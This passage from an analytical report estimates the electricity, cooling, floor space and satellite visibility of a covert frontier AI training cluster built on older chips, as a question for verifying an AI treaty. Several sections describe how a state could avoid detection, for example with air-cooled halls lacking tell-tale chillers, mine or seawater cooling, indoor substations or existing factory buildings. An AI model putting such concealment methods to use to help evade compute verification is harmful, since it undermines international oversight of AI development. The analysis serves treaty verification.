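| V100, 16-bit | 12nm | 2.6 million | 33 MW | 0.83 GW | 1.7 GW |
| P100, 16-bit | 16nm | 16 million | 200 MW | 4.9 GW | 9.8 GW |
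| M40, 32-bit | 28nm | 47 million | 490 MW | 12 GW | 25 GW |

The bottom two rows are mostly cautionary. Most of the M40's 25 GW is due to its old design. The V100 is a more sensible benchmark for a state with modest design skills, because a company manufactured it in quantity on a mature node.

A state with excellent designers could do better. If it reproduced the B200's design at 12nm, including the 8-bit circuits, and lost efficiency only because of the older process, the run would take about 0.36 GW using the process factor of 2.33 from *Defying Moore*, or about 0.5 GW using TSMC's larger factor. But nobody has built such a chip. It would need much more silicon area for the same speed, and the state would have to match everything Nvidia got right, with less experience and probably worse memory.

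Multiplying the H100's 0.24 GW by the low and high energy penalties for each process gives roughly 0.5 to 1.7 GW for 12nm to 16nm and 1.2 to 7.3 GW for 28nm. These ranges seem more useful for estimating a treaty violator's power needs than any single row of the table.

### Cities, power stations and data centers

The V100 cluster would draw about 1.7 GW, which is roughly Seattle's peak electricity use, according to Ostrovsky. Seattle's average is closer to 1 GW, and a training cluster does not slow down at night, so over its 100 days the cluster would use about 4 million megawatt-hours, compared with 2.5 million for the city. When Colossus drew 150 MW in Memphis, that was 5% of the local utility's peak demand, which implies a peak of around 3 GW. The V100 cluster would take more than half of that.

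The largest power station in the United States can generate about 7 GW. A P100 cluster would need nearly 10 GW, and the M40 cluster would need about 25 GW, or the output of three and a half such stations. Epoch AI estimates that all the AI data centers in the world had a combined capacity of about 30 GW at the end of 2025. A state could not keep a 25 GW cluster secret, and would have trouble building it at all.

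The other results look less extraordinary next to the AI data centers of 2026. The V100 cluster's IT power, which excludes cooling, would be about 1.4 GW, a third more than the 1,037 MW at New Carlisle in April. The record for IT power at a single site has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, and if that continues, commercial sites will pass 1.4 GW within months. The 12nm cluster with the B200's design would need 360 MW, slightly more than the 300 MW xAI was using to run 200,000 GPUs at Colossus in May 2025.

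The largest modern sites also have far more capacity than a single frontier run requires. Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, calculated that Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta site could complete 23 runs the size of GPT-4 every month. That is 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP a month, so as of December 2025 the site could do a 10^27 FLOP run in a little over two months. The V100 cluster would take 100 days to do the same run, and would draw more power throughout than any of these sites did in April 2026.

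### Which assumption moves the answer most?

The choice of chip affects the power requirement far more than any other input. The table below starts from the V100 cluster at 1.7 GW and changes one input at a time.

| Input | Value used | Alternative | Result for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip | V100 | B200 design at 12nm | 0.36 GW |
| Chip | V100 | P100 | 9.8 GW |
| Utilization | 35% | 40% | 1.4 GW |
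| Utilization | 35% | 15% | 3.9 GW |
| Server overhead | 1.74 | 2.87 | 2.7 GW |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 GW |
| PUE | 1.2 | 1.55 | 2.1 GW |
| Duration | 100 days | 180 days | 0.9 GW |

The unfavorable alternatives all come from real systems. The 15% utilization and the overhead of 2.87 come from Google's first TPU and its server. The PUE of 1.55 was the industry average in 2022, according to SemiAnalysis. Falcon-180B, a model from the United Arab Emirates, had the longest disclosed training run among recent large models, at 180 days, though a state with no commercial rivals could take longer.

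If utilization, overhead and PUE were all unfavorable, a state's V100 cluster would draw about 8 GW, five times the baseline. Replacing the P100 with the best imaginable 12nm design changes the power estimate by a factor of 27, even though the two chips use nearly the same manufacturing process. An analyst who knows which lithography machines a state has, but nothing about its chip designers, therefore knows rather little about how much power its cluster would draw.

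Assuming the same 35% utilization for every chip favors the older ones, because a cluster that needs more chips is harder to keep busy. A single slow chip is not especially hard to keep busy, since its memory has more time to deliver the next numbers. The largest known training clusters in 2025 had 100,000 to 200,000 chips, while the V100 cluster would have 2.6 million, about 16 times as many as an H100 cluster of equal speed. Each chip would do a smaller share of the work, but the chips would still have to combine their results at every step, and the traffic between them would not shrink in proportion. EPRI also expects memory and communication to become tighter bottlenecks as clusters grow. No known run has used millions of accelerators, so 35% at that scale is an optimistic assumption. A larger network would also use more power, which would push the server overhead above 1.74.

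But the formula also assumes that every chip draws its full rated power throughout the run, which overstates the average draw. EPRI cites an estimate that AI servers average about 70% of their rated capacity. At that rate, the V100 cluster would average about 1.2 GW, and chips that spend more time waiting would probably draw somewhat less. This lowers the electricity bill and the heat, but the builder would still need transformers and cooling equipment for close to 1.7 GW, because the load can rise to its peak at any time.

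### Why one figure for "mature-node power" misleads

A mature-node cluster that matches GPT-6 Astra could need 0.36, 1.7 or 25 GW, depending on its chips. The highest figure is for M40s and the lowest is for a 12nm design that no one has built, so people may choose whichever figure supports their view on whether such a cluster could be hidden. The M40 figure doesn't show that hiding one is impossible, because a violator would use other chips.

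The power needed depends as much on the size of the training run as on the chip. With V100s, a run the size of GPT-4 takes 33 MW, only 50% more than OpenAI's own cluster drew. Astra takes 50 times more on the same chips. A published power figure that leaves out the process node, the quality of the chip design, or the size or duration of the run is close to useless for deciding whether satellites or electricity records would reveal the site.

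### The final run is only part of the work

Matching a frontier developer would take more computation than matching its final training run, because developers also use a great deal on experiments, failed attempts and models they never release. In the estimates Ostrovsky presents for OpenAI and two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, the final runs took less than a quarter of the computing budget for research and development.

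If the same held for a secret program, the V100 cluster would need more than 16 million megawatt-hours in total, or over 400 days at full power. A violator could reduce this by copying published methods, and DeepSeek's results suggest that the reduction can be large. The program would probably still have to run some experiments on its own hardware, because software written for Nvidia's chips would need a lot of adaptation to run on a new accelerator, and the problems of running millions of chips tend to appear only at that scale.

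The experiments would make the load last longer but would not necessarily raise its peak, because they could use the same machines before the final run begins. EPRI expects commercial clusters to draw power more or less continuously because the hardware costs too much to leave idle between runs. A government might accept idle machines to preserve secrecy, but every idle month would delay the model it wants.

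### A target that keeps moving

Frontier runs will probably need much more power by the end of the decade. Epoch AI and EPRI forecast that the largest will draw 4 to 16 GW in 2030, after passing 1 to 2 GW by 2028. The forecast divides the yearly growth in training computation by the growth in run length and in energy efficiency. With round historical numbers, computation grows fourfold a year, runs get 26% longer and hardware becomes 40% more efficient, so power grows by a factor of

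4 ÷ (1.26 × 1.4) = 2.27

The forecasters assume that, until 2030, computation will grow 4.2-fold a year and efficiency will improve by 33–52% a year. They expect runs to lengthen by only 10–20% a year, since a developer who trains for too long loses to a rival who starts later with better chips. On these assumptions, power use grows 2.2- to 2.9-fold a year.

The forecast is uncertain, partly because its three growth rates may depend on one another. If runs stop getting longer, for example, companies might accept slower growth in computation instead of building clusters faster. Epoch AI also says it did not model in detail whether anyone can supply this much electricity. The largest known run has also fallen behind the assumed pace. Grok 3 took about 4 × 10^26 FLOP in early 2025. Growth of 4.2 times a year from there would have produced a run of about 4 × 10^27 FLOP by October 2026, four times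 the size of Astra. Grok 3 was unusually large for its date, which explains some of the shortfall, and companies may have done larger runs without disclosing them.

Even slower growth would be hard on a state with mature-node chips, because the forecast relies on efficiency gains that the state would mostly miss. According to Epoch AI, the record for power at a single data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, while the record for computing capacity has doubled every seven. Those rates imply about 40% more computation per watt each year. Better designs would give the state some of that improvement, but a fixed manufacturing process would limit how long it could continue.

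If it got none, and each year frontier computation grew 4.2-fold and runs lengthened by 15%, the power needed to keep up would grow 3.7-fold a year. A V100 cluster that matched the frontier with 1.7 GW in late 2026 would need about 6 GW a year later and 22 GW the year after that, so the state could match one frontier run, at great expense, but not the next.

This assumes that everyone else keeps scaling up. Under an agreement that limits training, the lawful frontier would shrink or stop growing, so a violator would not have to keep scaling up to match it. A run of 10^27 FLOP would be a thousand times the limit in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty, and it would take as much power in 2030 as in 2026.

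## What does it take to cool such a cluster?

Computing stores no energy, so practically all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, and the cooling system has to remove that heat as fast as it is produced. A V100 cluster drawing 1.7 GW gives off 1.7 GW of heat, including the heat from its pumps and fans.

Power stations routinely get rid of this much heat. A nuclear station that produces 1,000 MW of electricity generates up to 2,000 MW of waste heat, according to *Cooling Water Options for the New Generation of Nuclear Power Stations* (Turnpenny, Coughlan and colleagues, 2010). The V100 cluster would therefore give off about as much heat as a nuclear station that produces 850 MW of electricity. Cooling would not stop a competent state from building the cluster, but the cooling method affects how much extra power and water the site needs and what equipment has to stand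 outside the buildings.

### From the chip to the outdoors

Masanet (2026), in *Estimating data center water use*, explains data center cooling by following the heat from one loop of fluid to the next. In a large conventional site it takes four steps:

1. Heat flows from the chip into a piece of metal pressed against it. In an air-cooled server, fans blow air past metal fins. In a liquid-cooled server, coolant runs through a hollow plate.
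2. The warm air or coolant passes its heat to a separate water loop through a heat exchanger, which keeps the two fluids apart.
3. A chiller, which works like a refrigerator, cools this water and moves the heat into a hotter loop.
4. The hotter loop carries the heat outdoors and releases it into the air or a body of water.

Chillers use a lot of electricity, but a builder can leave them out if the servers tolerate warm coolant. Heat flows from hot to cold without refrigeration, so coolant that may enter the servers at 45°C needs no chilling until the outdoor air reaches about 40°C, by Masanet's rule of thumb. In *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling*, Zhang, Masanet and Wang (2026) simulated 57 cities and found that 49°C coolant would make chillers unnecessary almost all year in every climate zone. With evaporative cooling, 33°C was enough. Air-cooled servers typically take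 in air at about 25°C, so they need chillers on many more days.

Warmer coolant makes the chips use more power, because hotter transistors leak more current. In the simulations by Zhang and colleagues, a site with evaporative cooling used the least electricity overall when the coolant was at 31°C in Hong Kong and 21°C in San Francisco. The best temperature would probably be lower for 28nm chips, because their older transistors leak more.

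### Air, evaporation or a river

| Method | Electricity for cooling | Water | Outdoor equipment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air-cooled chiller | High | Almost none | Rows of refrigeration units with fans |
| Dry cooler without a chiller | Low with warm coolant, higher on hot days | Almost none | Large banks of finned pipes and fans |
| Evaporative tower | Low, higher if a chiller also runs | High | Towers, sometimes with visible vapor |
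| Once-through river or sea water | Mostly for pumps | Very large flow, nearly all returned | Intake and outfall |

Air-cooled chillers would noticeably increase the cluster's peak power. SPX Cooling, which makes cooling towers and so has an interest in the comparison, cites a full-load figure of 1.25 kilowatts per ton of cooling in Denver, against 0.43 for water-cooled chillers. (A ton is about 3.5 kilowatts of heat.) The V100 cluster's servers and network would give off about 1.4 GW of heat, so air-cooled chillers would draw about 0.5 GW at full load and water-cooled ones 0.17 GW. Chillers don't run at full load all year, but a site that relied on air-cooled ones could peak above 1.9 GW.

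Published estimates disagree on how much extra power dry cooling needs. *AI Data Centers and the Water Use Feedback Loop* (2026), which compiles figures from earlier studies, puts the penalty at 25–35% relative to evaporative towers. Zhang and colleagues find almost no penalty for liquid-cooled servers, with a median PUE of 1.075 for dry cooling and 1.083 for evaporative cooling. The most likely reason for the difference is that many older dry-cooled sites needed chillers, while servers cooled with warm liquid mostly don't. Operating data in the Uptime Institute's *Dry cooling energy performance can rival evaporative cooling* (2026) also suggest that design and day-to-day management matter more than the type of system.

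Hot weather is still a problem because the fans have to run faster. Fan power rises roughly with the cube of fan speed, so a dry-cooled site's PUE can be well above its annual average in summer, as *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) points out. The builder has to provide enough power for the hottest days or slow the chips down when they come.

### How much air and water?

A cubic meter of air absorbs about 18 kilojoules when it warms by 15°C. A cubic meter of water absorbs about 42 megajoules when it warms by 10°C, over 2,000 times as much as the air, and about 2,450 megajoules when it evaporates. The next table uses these amounts to show how much air or water would be needed to remove the heat from four of the clusters in the power estimates above. The results are simple calculations, not published estimates, and each column assumes that one method removes all the heat.

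| Cluster for a 10^27 FLOP run | Heat | Air, warmed by 15°C (cubic meters per second) | Water lost by evaporation (cubic meters per day) | River or sea water, warmed by 10°C (cubic meters per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B200 | 0.15 GW | 8,300 | 5,300 | 3.6 |
| B200 design at 12nm | 0.36 GW | 20,000 | 13,000 | 8.6 |
| V100 | 1.7 GW | 94,000 | 60,000 | 41 |
| M40 | 25 GW | 1.4 million | 880,000 | 600 |

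To move 94,000 cubic meters of air a second at a speed of 3 meters a second, the V100 cluster would need about 31,000 square meters of openings, roughly the area of a wall 15 meters high and 2 kilometers long. Faster air would need smaller openings but much more fan power.

Evaporating 60,000 cubic meters of water a day is a lot for a data center. Google's data centers in The Dalles, Oregon, used 355 million gallons in 2021, or 29% of the city's total, according to Zhang and colleagues. The V100 cluster would evaporate that much in about 22 days. Its daily water use would be less unusual for a power station. Each of the three reactors at Palo Verde in Arizona evaporates about 76,000 cubic meters a day, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Cooling Power Plants*, and the plant uses treated sewage piped 60 kilometers from Phoenix.

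Actual water use would depend on the climate and on how the operators run the towers. Zhang and colleagues estimate 0.38 to 2.63 liters per kilowatt-hour of IT electricity, which for this cluster means 13,000 to 88,000 cubic meters a day. In cool weather, some of the heat passes into the air without evaporating water, while chillers add heat of their own. A builder short of water could also spray only on hot days. In the simulations, spraying only above 30°C reduced median water use by 98%, which would bring the cluster's average below 1,000 cubic meters a day.

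A closed, dry cooling system needs water mainly for its initial fill. Scaling up Masanet's estimate for a 100 MW data center gives a fill of 7,000 to 21,000 cubic meters for the V100 cluster, less than cooling towers would evaporate in half a day.

The cooling towers need not be tall. At Chinon in France, each 905 MW reactor has one fan-driven tower, 30 meters high and 155 meters across. At a typical efficiency of about one third, such a reactor must shed roughly 1.8 GW of heat, so one such tower could in principle cool the whole V100 cluster. The tower would have to be larger if the cluster's water returned to it cooler than a power station's does.

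Once-through cooling would take about 41 cubic meters of water a second, less than half the 90 that the World Nuclear Association gives for a 1,600 MW reactor in Britain. Turnpenny and colleagues say this kind of cooling uses little or no land on the site, and that its visual impact is an occasional slick or patch of foam at the outfall. But temperature limits can restrict its use. In 2010 the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama had to halve its output to keep the river below 32°C. A government hiding a cluster could ignore its own rules on warm discharges, but the cooling would still be less effective when the river was warm. How easily a satellite could see the warm water depends on how fast it mixes and cools.

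### More heat, but less of it in each rack

Older chips produce more heat in total but are easier to cool individually. Fans and metal fins can remove the 300 watts of a V100, but a B200 gives off 1,000. Nvidia also packs 72 chips of that generation into one rack, a cabinet a little over 2 meters tall, so that they can exchange data quickly. According to Epoch AI, such a rack draws over 100 kilowatts, compared with about 10 for a rack in a data center not used for AI. Air can't carry that much heat away fast enough, so the rack needs liquid cooling.

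At 10 kilowatts per rack, the V100 cluster would fill about 140,000 racks, with 19 chips in each. The equivalent B200 cluster would fit in about 1,000 racks. The older cluster would produce 11 times as much heat but spread it over 140 times as many racks.

The racks alone would cover about 70,000 square meters, at half a square meter each. With aisles, at 3 square meters per rack, they would need 420,000 square meters, or 59 soccer fields. Real buildings also need space for electrical and cooling equipment. In Sines, Portugal, the company Start Campus planned buildings of 59,440 square meters that could each supply up to 120 MW to servers, according to the *Parecer da Comissão de Avaliação* (2024), an assessment led by Portugal's environment agency (Agência Portuguesa do Ambiente). The V100 cluster would fill twelve of these buildings, which would have about 700,000 square meters of floor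 space in total.

That is a lot of building, but the land it needs is not unusual for a large AI data center. The Sines plan put 495 MW of IT power on about 60 hectares. At the same density, the V100 cluster would need 170 hectares. OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, covers 350 hectares for a planned 1.2 GW.

A state could also pack old chips more tightly by cooling them with water. In an interview for CleanTechnica's *Norwegian Data Center Finds The Ideal Home In A Retired Mine* (2018), the data center's marketing director said that air cooling can usually handle up to 7 to 8 kilowatts per rack, and water cooling up to 50. At 50 kilowatts per rack, the V100 cluster would need 28,000 racks, and shorter cables would make its 2.6 million chips easier to connect. The builder would have to make and install millions of liquid-cooled plates, but the halls would be about a fifth of the size.

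Racks at 10 kilowatts give off little enough heat that the builder could also cool them with outdoor air, an option a modern cluster lacks. Epoch AI explains that AI data centers have to put their cooling equipment outside because they are too dense to blow the hot air out of the sides of the building. In a cool climate, fans could draw filtered outdoor air through the halls of the older cluster and push it out through the walls, with no chillers running for much of the year. The site would then have huge vents but might lack the rows of chillers that analysts use to recognize AI data centers and estimate their power. It would still need some refrigeration for warm days, unless the state was willing to pause training.

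### Data centers cooled by lakes, fjords and the sea

Wasil and colleagues mention building underground and pumping the heat into a large body of water among the ways to hide a cluster. Some openly declared sites already use these methods, though the documented examples are far smaller than 1.7 GW.

The most ambitious plan for seawater cooling is at Sines, where Start Campus intends to reuse a sea basin built for a coal power station that closed in 2021. Jacobs' *Delivering Europe’s largest and most sustainable data center* describes a design in which fresh water circulates inside the data center and passes its heat to seawater through heat exchangers. The system will eventually move about 1,000 cubic meters of seawater a minute, according to ITPro's *Inside the Sines DC, possibly the coolest data center in the world*. If the seawater warmed by 10°C, that flow could carry away about 700 MW,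 or two fifths of the V100 cluster's heat.

Sines so far shows only what engineers are prepared to design at this scale, since they have not yet run it. The site had only 33 MW of IT power in July 2026, and Epoch AI's *Start Campus Sines Data Campus* (2026) lists its cooling equipment as evaporative towers and air-cooled chillers. Capacity's *Data centre of the month* (2026) reported in August that the company still planned to build the full seawater system with its second building and would use conventional cooling until then. Even with an existing basin, the 2024 plans included 2.3 kilometers of tunnels and a new intake structure 52 by 62 meters and 30 meters deep. A secret project would have to do similar work on the shore without attracting attention, or take over a power station that already had the intakes.

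Lake cooling has been used for longer at a smaller scale. The Swiss National Supercomputing Centre's pumping station, in a park in central Lugano, can draw up to 760 liters of 6°C lake water a second from a depth of 45 meters (CSCS 2015). The V100 cluster would need more than 50 times that flow.

Putting the servers under the sea removes the buildings from the land but can leave some equipment visible. An undersea data center off Shanghai began operating in May 2026, according to China Daily's *Waves with world's first wind power undersea data center* (2026). It lies 10 meters down, and offshoreWIND.biz (2026) gives its capacity as 2.3 MW in the first phase and 24 MW with the second. Its power equipment sits on a platform above the water, according to Caixin Global (2026). Matching the V100 cluster would take nearly 60 such sites at 24 MW each.

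The closest existing model for a hidden cluster is the Lefdal Mine Datacenter in western Norway, which operates openly in a former mine. Its halls lie 150 meters inside a mountain and below the level of the neighboring fjord, so bringing in cold water takes little pumping. One level has twelve heat exchangers of 7.5 MW each, or 90 MW in total, according to the news site BeBeez. According to the trade promotion site Business Norway, the mine has 120,000 square meters of floor space, could eventually support more than 200 MW, and has a PUE of 1.08 to 1.15.

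Seven mines, each developed to 200 MW, could hold the V100 cluster, with about 230 heat exchangers of the same size in total. Using 12nm chips that matched the B200's design would cut the IT power to about 300 MW, or one and a half mines. The V100s for a training run the size of GPT-4's would draw 33 MW and need less than half the cooling capacity already installed on that one level.

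## What do ordinary satellite photographs reveal?

Ordinary daylight photographs from satellites can show most of a cluster's cooling equipment, its power lines and, for a year or two, its construction site, unless the cluster is inside a mountain. Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images at ten meters per pixel, enough to show cleared land or a new roof. Paid images from commercial satellites, at 30 to 50 centimeters per pixel, show individual machines. They cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*. At the lowest price, one pass over China's 9.6 million square kilometers would cost about $140 million, so private analysts buy detailed images only of places they already suspect, while governments with their own satellites can search more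 widely.

### From a tip to a building

Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the fullest public account of how to find these sites. Epoch's analysts usually begin with a company announcement, a news story, a social media post or someone else's database. For example, The New York Times alerted them to Amazon data centers in Mississippi. After reading that some were in Madison County, they looked over images of the county, noticed a large patch of freshly cleared land, and matched the buildings on it to an Amazon site they had already mapped in Indiana. They have also found sites by accident. While looking for a Meta data center in an Ohio business park, they came across an Amazon data center and a Microsoft one.

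Three kinds of equipment, taken together, distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse or factory:

- cooling units, which are usually rectangular boxes with fans on top
- backup generators, which look like shipping containers in a neat row beside the building
- a substation, which in the United States is an open gray slab covered with transformers and cables

A warehouse of the same size would have trucks and loading bays along its edges instead.

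A state that wanted to hide a cluster could probably do without backup generators. A training run saves its progress regularly, so a power cut would lose some hours of work but wouldn't drive away customers. Even commercial sites sometimes have backup capacity far below their peak load, increasingly so at the largest. The state could also put the substation indoors, as many are in China and the Gulf for ordinary reasons such as heat and noise, although the cables would still have to come out of the building. But the cluster could not run without cooling, so analysts rely on cooling equipment more than any other sign.

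### Counting fans

Epoch AI estimates a site's power from its cooling equipment in five steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling unit, such as an air-cooled chiller or an evaporative tower.
2. Count the fans on each unit, and measure their diameter and the unit's floor area.
3. Convert these measurements into the heat one unit can remove, using curves fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products.
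4. Calculate the IT power: capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.
5. Calculate the facility power: IT power × peak PUE.

The cooling overhead in step 4 allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Peak PUE is the site's maximum load divided by its maximum IT load, so it is a little higher than the annual average. Epoch AI assumes 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for most others.

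One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 MW. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. The industry counts 3 gallons per minute as one cooling-tower ton, or 4,396 watts, so the permit implies a capacity of 211.7 MW, within 1% of the model's estimate.

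Most estimates are less exact than that. Epoch AI expects 80% of its IT power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Judging by product specifications, errors could be up to a factor of two, because the same cooling unit can remove more or less heat depending on how its owner runs it. Where the analysts had another figure for comparison, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of it. This comparison makes the model look somewhat more accurate than it is, because the analysts had adjusted it to fit the same reference data after its initial errors were larger.

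A power estimate accurate to within a factor of 1.4 is still good enough for many purposes. The V100 cluster, with about 1.4 GW of IT power, would be estimated at between 1.0 and 1.9 GW, so no one would mistake it for a small site. At about 30 MW per tower, it would need more than 50 towers like those in Omaha.

### Coolers that analysts misread or cannot see

The model's estimate depends on first identifying the type of cooling equipment correctly. Epoch AI applied its formula for evaporative towers to Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin and got 1.5 GW, but the units turned out to be air-cooled condensers. The analysts noticed the mistake because 1.5 GW was unrealistic for a building of that size. A smaller error could easily have gone unnoticed.

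Amazon's standard data center is harder to assess from satellite photographs because it has no obvious fans outside. It can still hold tens of thousands of Trainium AI chips, and the cooling model does not cover it. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips give off more heat in less space. That reasoning doesn't apply to a mature-node cluster cooled with outdoor air, which might look more like an Amazon building than like the sites analysts recognize most easily.

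The lower density of older chips also makes cooling towers look less unusual. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that 10,000 H100s fit into about 2,000 square meters, and that cooling towers beside such a small building are suspicious. Only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger buildings. Matching the H100s' computing capacity would take about 160,000 V100s, which at 10 kilowatts per rack would occupy about 25,000 square meters. The site would draw about 100 MW, ten times as much as the H100 site, but a building that size with three or four large cooling towers could pass for a factory.

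Koopmanschap and Barten's 10 MW threshold for satellites comes from a single test, in which a classifier written by Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. The hit rate doesn't include false alarms, which would matter a great deal in a search of a whole country. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), satellite images are unlikely to show whether a data center is used for AI, and may not always show whether a building is a data center or some other industrial building.

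### Huawei's data center at Horinger

The most detailed public study of a large site using chips made with an older process covers Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia. Huawei did not hide the campus. Land clearing began on October 8, 2023, after an official ceremony, and builders demolished villages to make room.

*What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) describes three zones of nearly identical three-story buildings. The buildings in the North zone have few or no cooling towers, so the researchers judged them unlikely to hold powerful AI chips and left them out. Four buildings in the West and South zones have roofs crowded with cooling equipment, and the cooling model estimates their combined IT capacity at 286 MW.

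Leaving out the North zone makes sense for modern AI servers. But a hall full of V100s might need no more cooling than a hall of ordinary servers, so an analyst who used the same rule to look for a mature-node cluster could find the right building and then dismiss it.

Several clues suggested which buildings were running. A building's exterior had to be finished, with generators in place and no construction under way. In one image, what looked like condensed water vapor hung above the cooling towers. In others, colored "ghosts" surrounded the tower fans. Imaging satellites typically record each color at a slightly different moment, so a turning fan appears in a different position in each color. Cars parked in front of a building were a weaker sign.

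In *Huawei Horinger*, Epoch AI's analysts used these clues to judge when buildings began operating. They counted Building 1 as operational from June 11, 2025, when its fans were moving. In March 2026 Building 4 had its towers, but a crane still stood over it and there was no vapor, so they did not count it until May. Building 5 followed in August. They expect Building 2 to start in late December 2026, partly because a local government announced in September that the building had passed a completion step.

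About 20 months passed between the first land clearing at Horinger and the first sign of operation. A satellite analyst watching for a treaty violation would have had that long to raise the alarm, if someone had thought to look there. A state that put its cluster in existing factory buildings would give less warning, because it would not need to clear land or build a new roof.

Epoch AI estimates that the three running buildings have 170 MW of IT power. This is less than their cooling equipment could support, because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. That share could not have come from photographs. The same adjustment lowers the estimate for all four buildings from 286 MW to about 216 MW.

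The images also could not show which chips were inside. Huawei's documents indicate that the campus has servers designed mainly for training and running large models. To infer the chip models, Cottier and Bye used Epoch AI's estimates of which chips Huawei was selling four months before each building started, which allowed time for delivery and installation. This gave about 105,000 Ascend 910Cs and 8,000 of the older 910Bs. Counting a 910C as 0.76 of an H100, the estimate comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000), about a fourteenth of what Colossus 2 had at the time.

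The estimate is plausible, since it would mean Horinger had taken about 11% of all the 910Cs sold. But the method would fail for a state with a secret fab, because the fab would publish no sales figures and have no outside customers whose purchases analysts could add up.

### A check on the energy penalty?

Dividing Horinger's 170 MW by its 81,000 H100-equivalents gives 2.1 kilowatts of IT power for each. The table compares this with the values for three American sites, based on figures from Epoch AI, and for the V100 cluster in the power estimates above.

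| Site or cluster | Main chips | IT power | H100-equivalents | Kilowatts per H100-equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stargate Abilene | Nvidia | 824 MW | 1,019,000 | 0.81 |
| Colossus 2 | Nvidia | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 | 0.84 |
| New Carlisle | Amazon Trainium | 1,037 MW | 818,000 | 1.27 |
| Horinger | Huawei Ascend 910C | 170 MW | 81,000 | 2.1 |
| V100 cluster (calculated) | Nvidia V100 | 1,380 MW | 167,000 | 8.3 |

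A B200 with its share of the server and network draws about 1.74 kilowatts and counts as 2.27 H100-equivalents, or about 0.77 kilowatts per H100-equivalent. Horinger needs 2.7 times as much power per H100-equivalent as a B200 system, and 1.7 times as much as an H100 system, which draws 1.22 kilowatts. The step from 7nm to 5nm would explain a factor of 1.4 by the figures in *Defying Moore*, or 1.6 by TSMC's, and Huawei's designs and servers could easily account for the rest.

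The figure of 2.1 kilowatts per chip at Horinger mostly restates what Epoch AI's analysts assumed about the 910C, so it does little to confirm those assumptions. Epoch AI divided the site's estimated IT power by the power that each chip and its share of the equipment should need, without counting the chips, and then multiplied the result by the chip's rated speed. The ends of the 90% interval would give 1.2 and 4.7 kilowatts per chip, and even that range treats the 170 MW as exact. A proper check would need a separate count of the chips, from delivery records or an inspection.

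Horinger's chips are 7nm-class, so they are also a poor guide to chips made on mature nodes. High power use per H100-equivalent doesn't necessarily indicate an old process, since Amazon's current chips at New Carlisle need about 1.5 times as much as the chips at the Nvidia sites.

The table shows how far an analyst could overestimate a site's computing power by assuming the wrong chips. Someone who measured the V100 cluster's 1,380 MW perfectly but assumed it used Nvidia's current chips would estimate 1.7 million H100-equivalents. Assuming Ascend 910Cs would give about 660,000. The true figure would be 167,000. For a treaty inspector, overestimating is the safer error because it makes the site look more alarming than it is.

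### Checking what owners announce

Satellite photographs are most useful when analysts know where to look and have a specific claim to test. The Federation of American Scientists used them to check the Ajman data center in the United Arab Emirates, a planned 100 MW site whose owner, Khazna, announced the start of construction on October 15, 2024. A Sentinel-2 image from the previous day shows the outline of the site and disturbed ground, so the announcement was accurate. An image from May 2024 shows two fenced construction yards, five months before any public mention of the project.

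Later announcements matched the photographs less well. On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations, and the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". The company had also promised to open the site by the third quarter of 2025, but its April statement moved completion of the first phase to December 2026, which fits the photographs much better.

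The study's other case was identifying equipment at xAI's Colossus, where three substations are visible. The local utility had published a labeled image listing one at 8 MW and another at 150 MW. The third is about as large as the 150 MW one, which suggests a similar capacity, and the utility's plans for the site are consistent with that. At 150 MW per substation, the V100 cluster would need about eleven. Estimates from the cooling equipment at Colossus ranged from 200 to 500 MW, compared with a published figure of 300 MW.

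In spring 2025, a flight commissioned to check on xAI's gas turbines photographed 35, although the company had permits for only 15. After public complaints, xAI began removing the extra turbines, and a satellite image from October shows 12. An aircraft found the violation, but the study's author thinks a satellite could have found it too.

In photographs taken before the roof goes on, the foundations may reveal how many rows of racks the builders have planned. Much less is visible once the building is finished, and according to the study, satellite photographs are better for following construction than for monitoring a site in use. A state that knew when satellites would pass overhead could cover the floor, but covering several hundred thousand square meters for months would be harder.

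### What does 46% coverage mean?

On December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The database launched in November 2025 with 13 American sites that held about 15% of the total, and by September 2026 it had 86 sites with 44%, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Much of the missing 54% is probably in places that no one is hiding. Epoch AI gives priority to the largest sites, generally leaves out those that opened before 2024, and acknowledges that many data centers below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing. With more staff and more images, it could presumably map a good deal of this. The 46% is therefore not a detection rate, and it doesn't show that a secret data center has about an even chance of escaping notice.

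However, the sites it has found were mostly easy ones that someone had already mentioned in public. Their number is better evidence of how well analysts can measure a known data center than of whether they could find an unknown one. Coverage is also thin in China, the country that matters most to the debate over secret clusters. Only three of the 86 sites in September were there, according to Globaïa's *The Build-out*, which attributes this to the limits of what open sources can verify.

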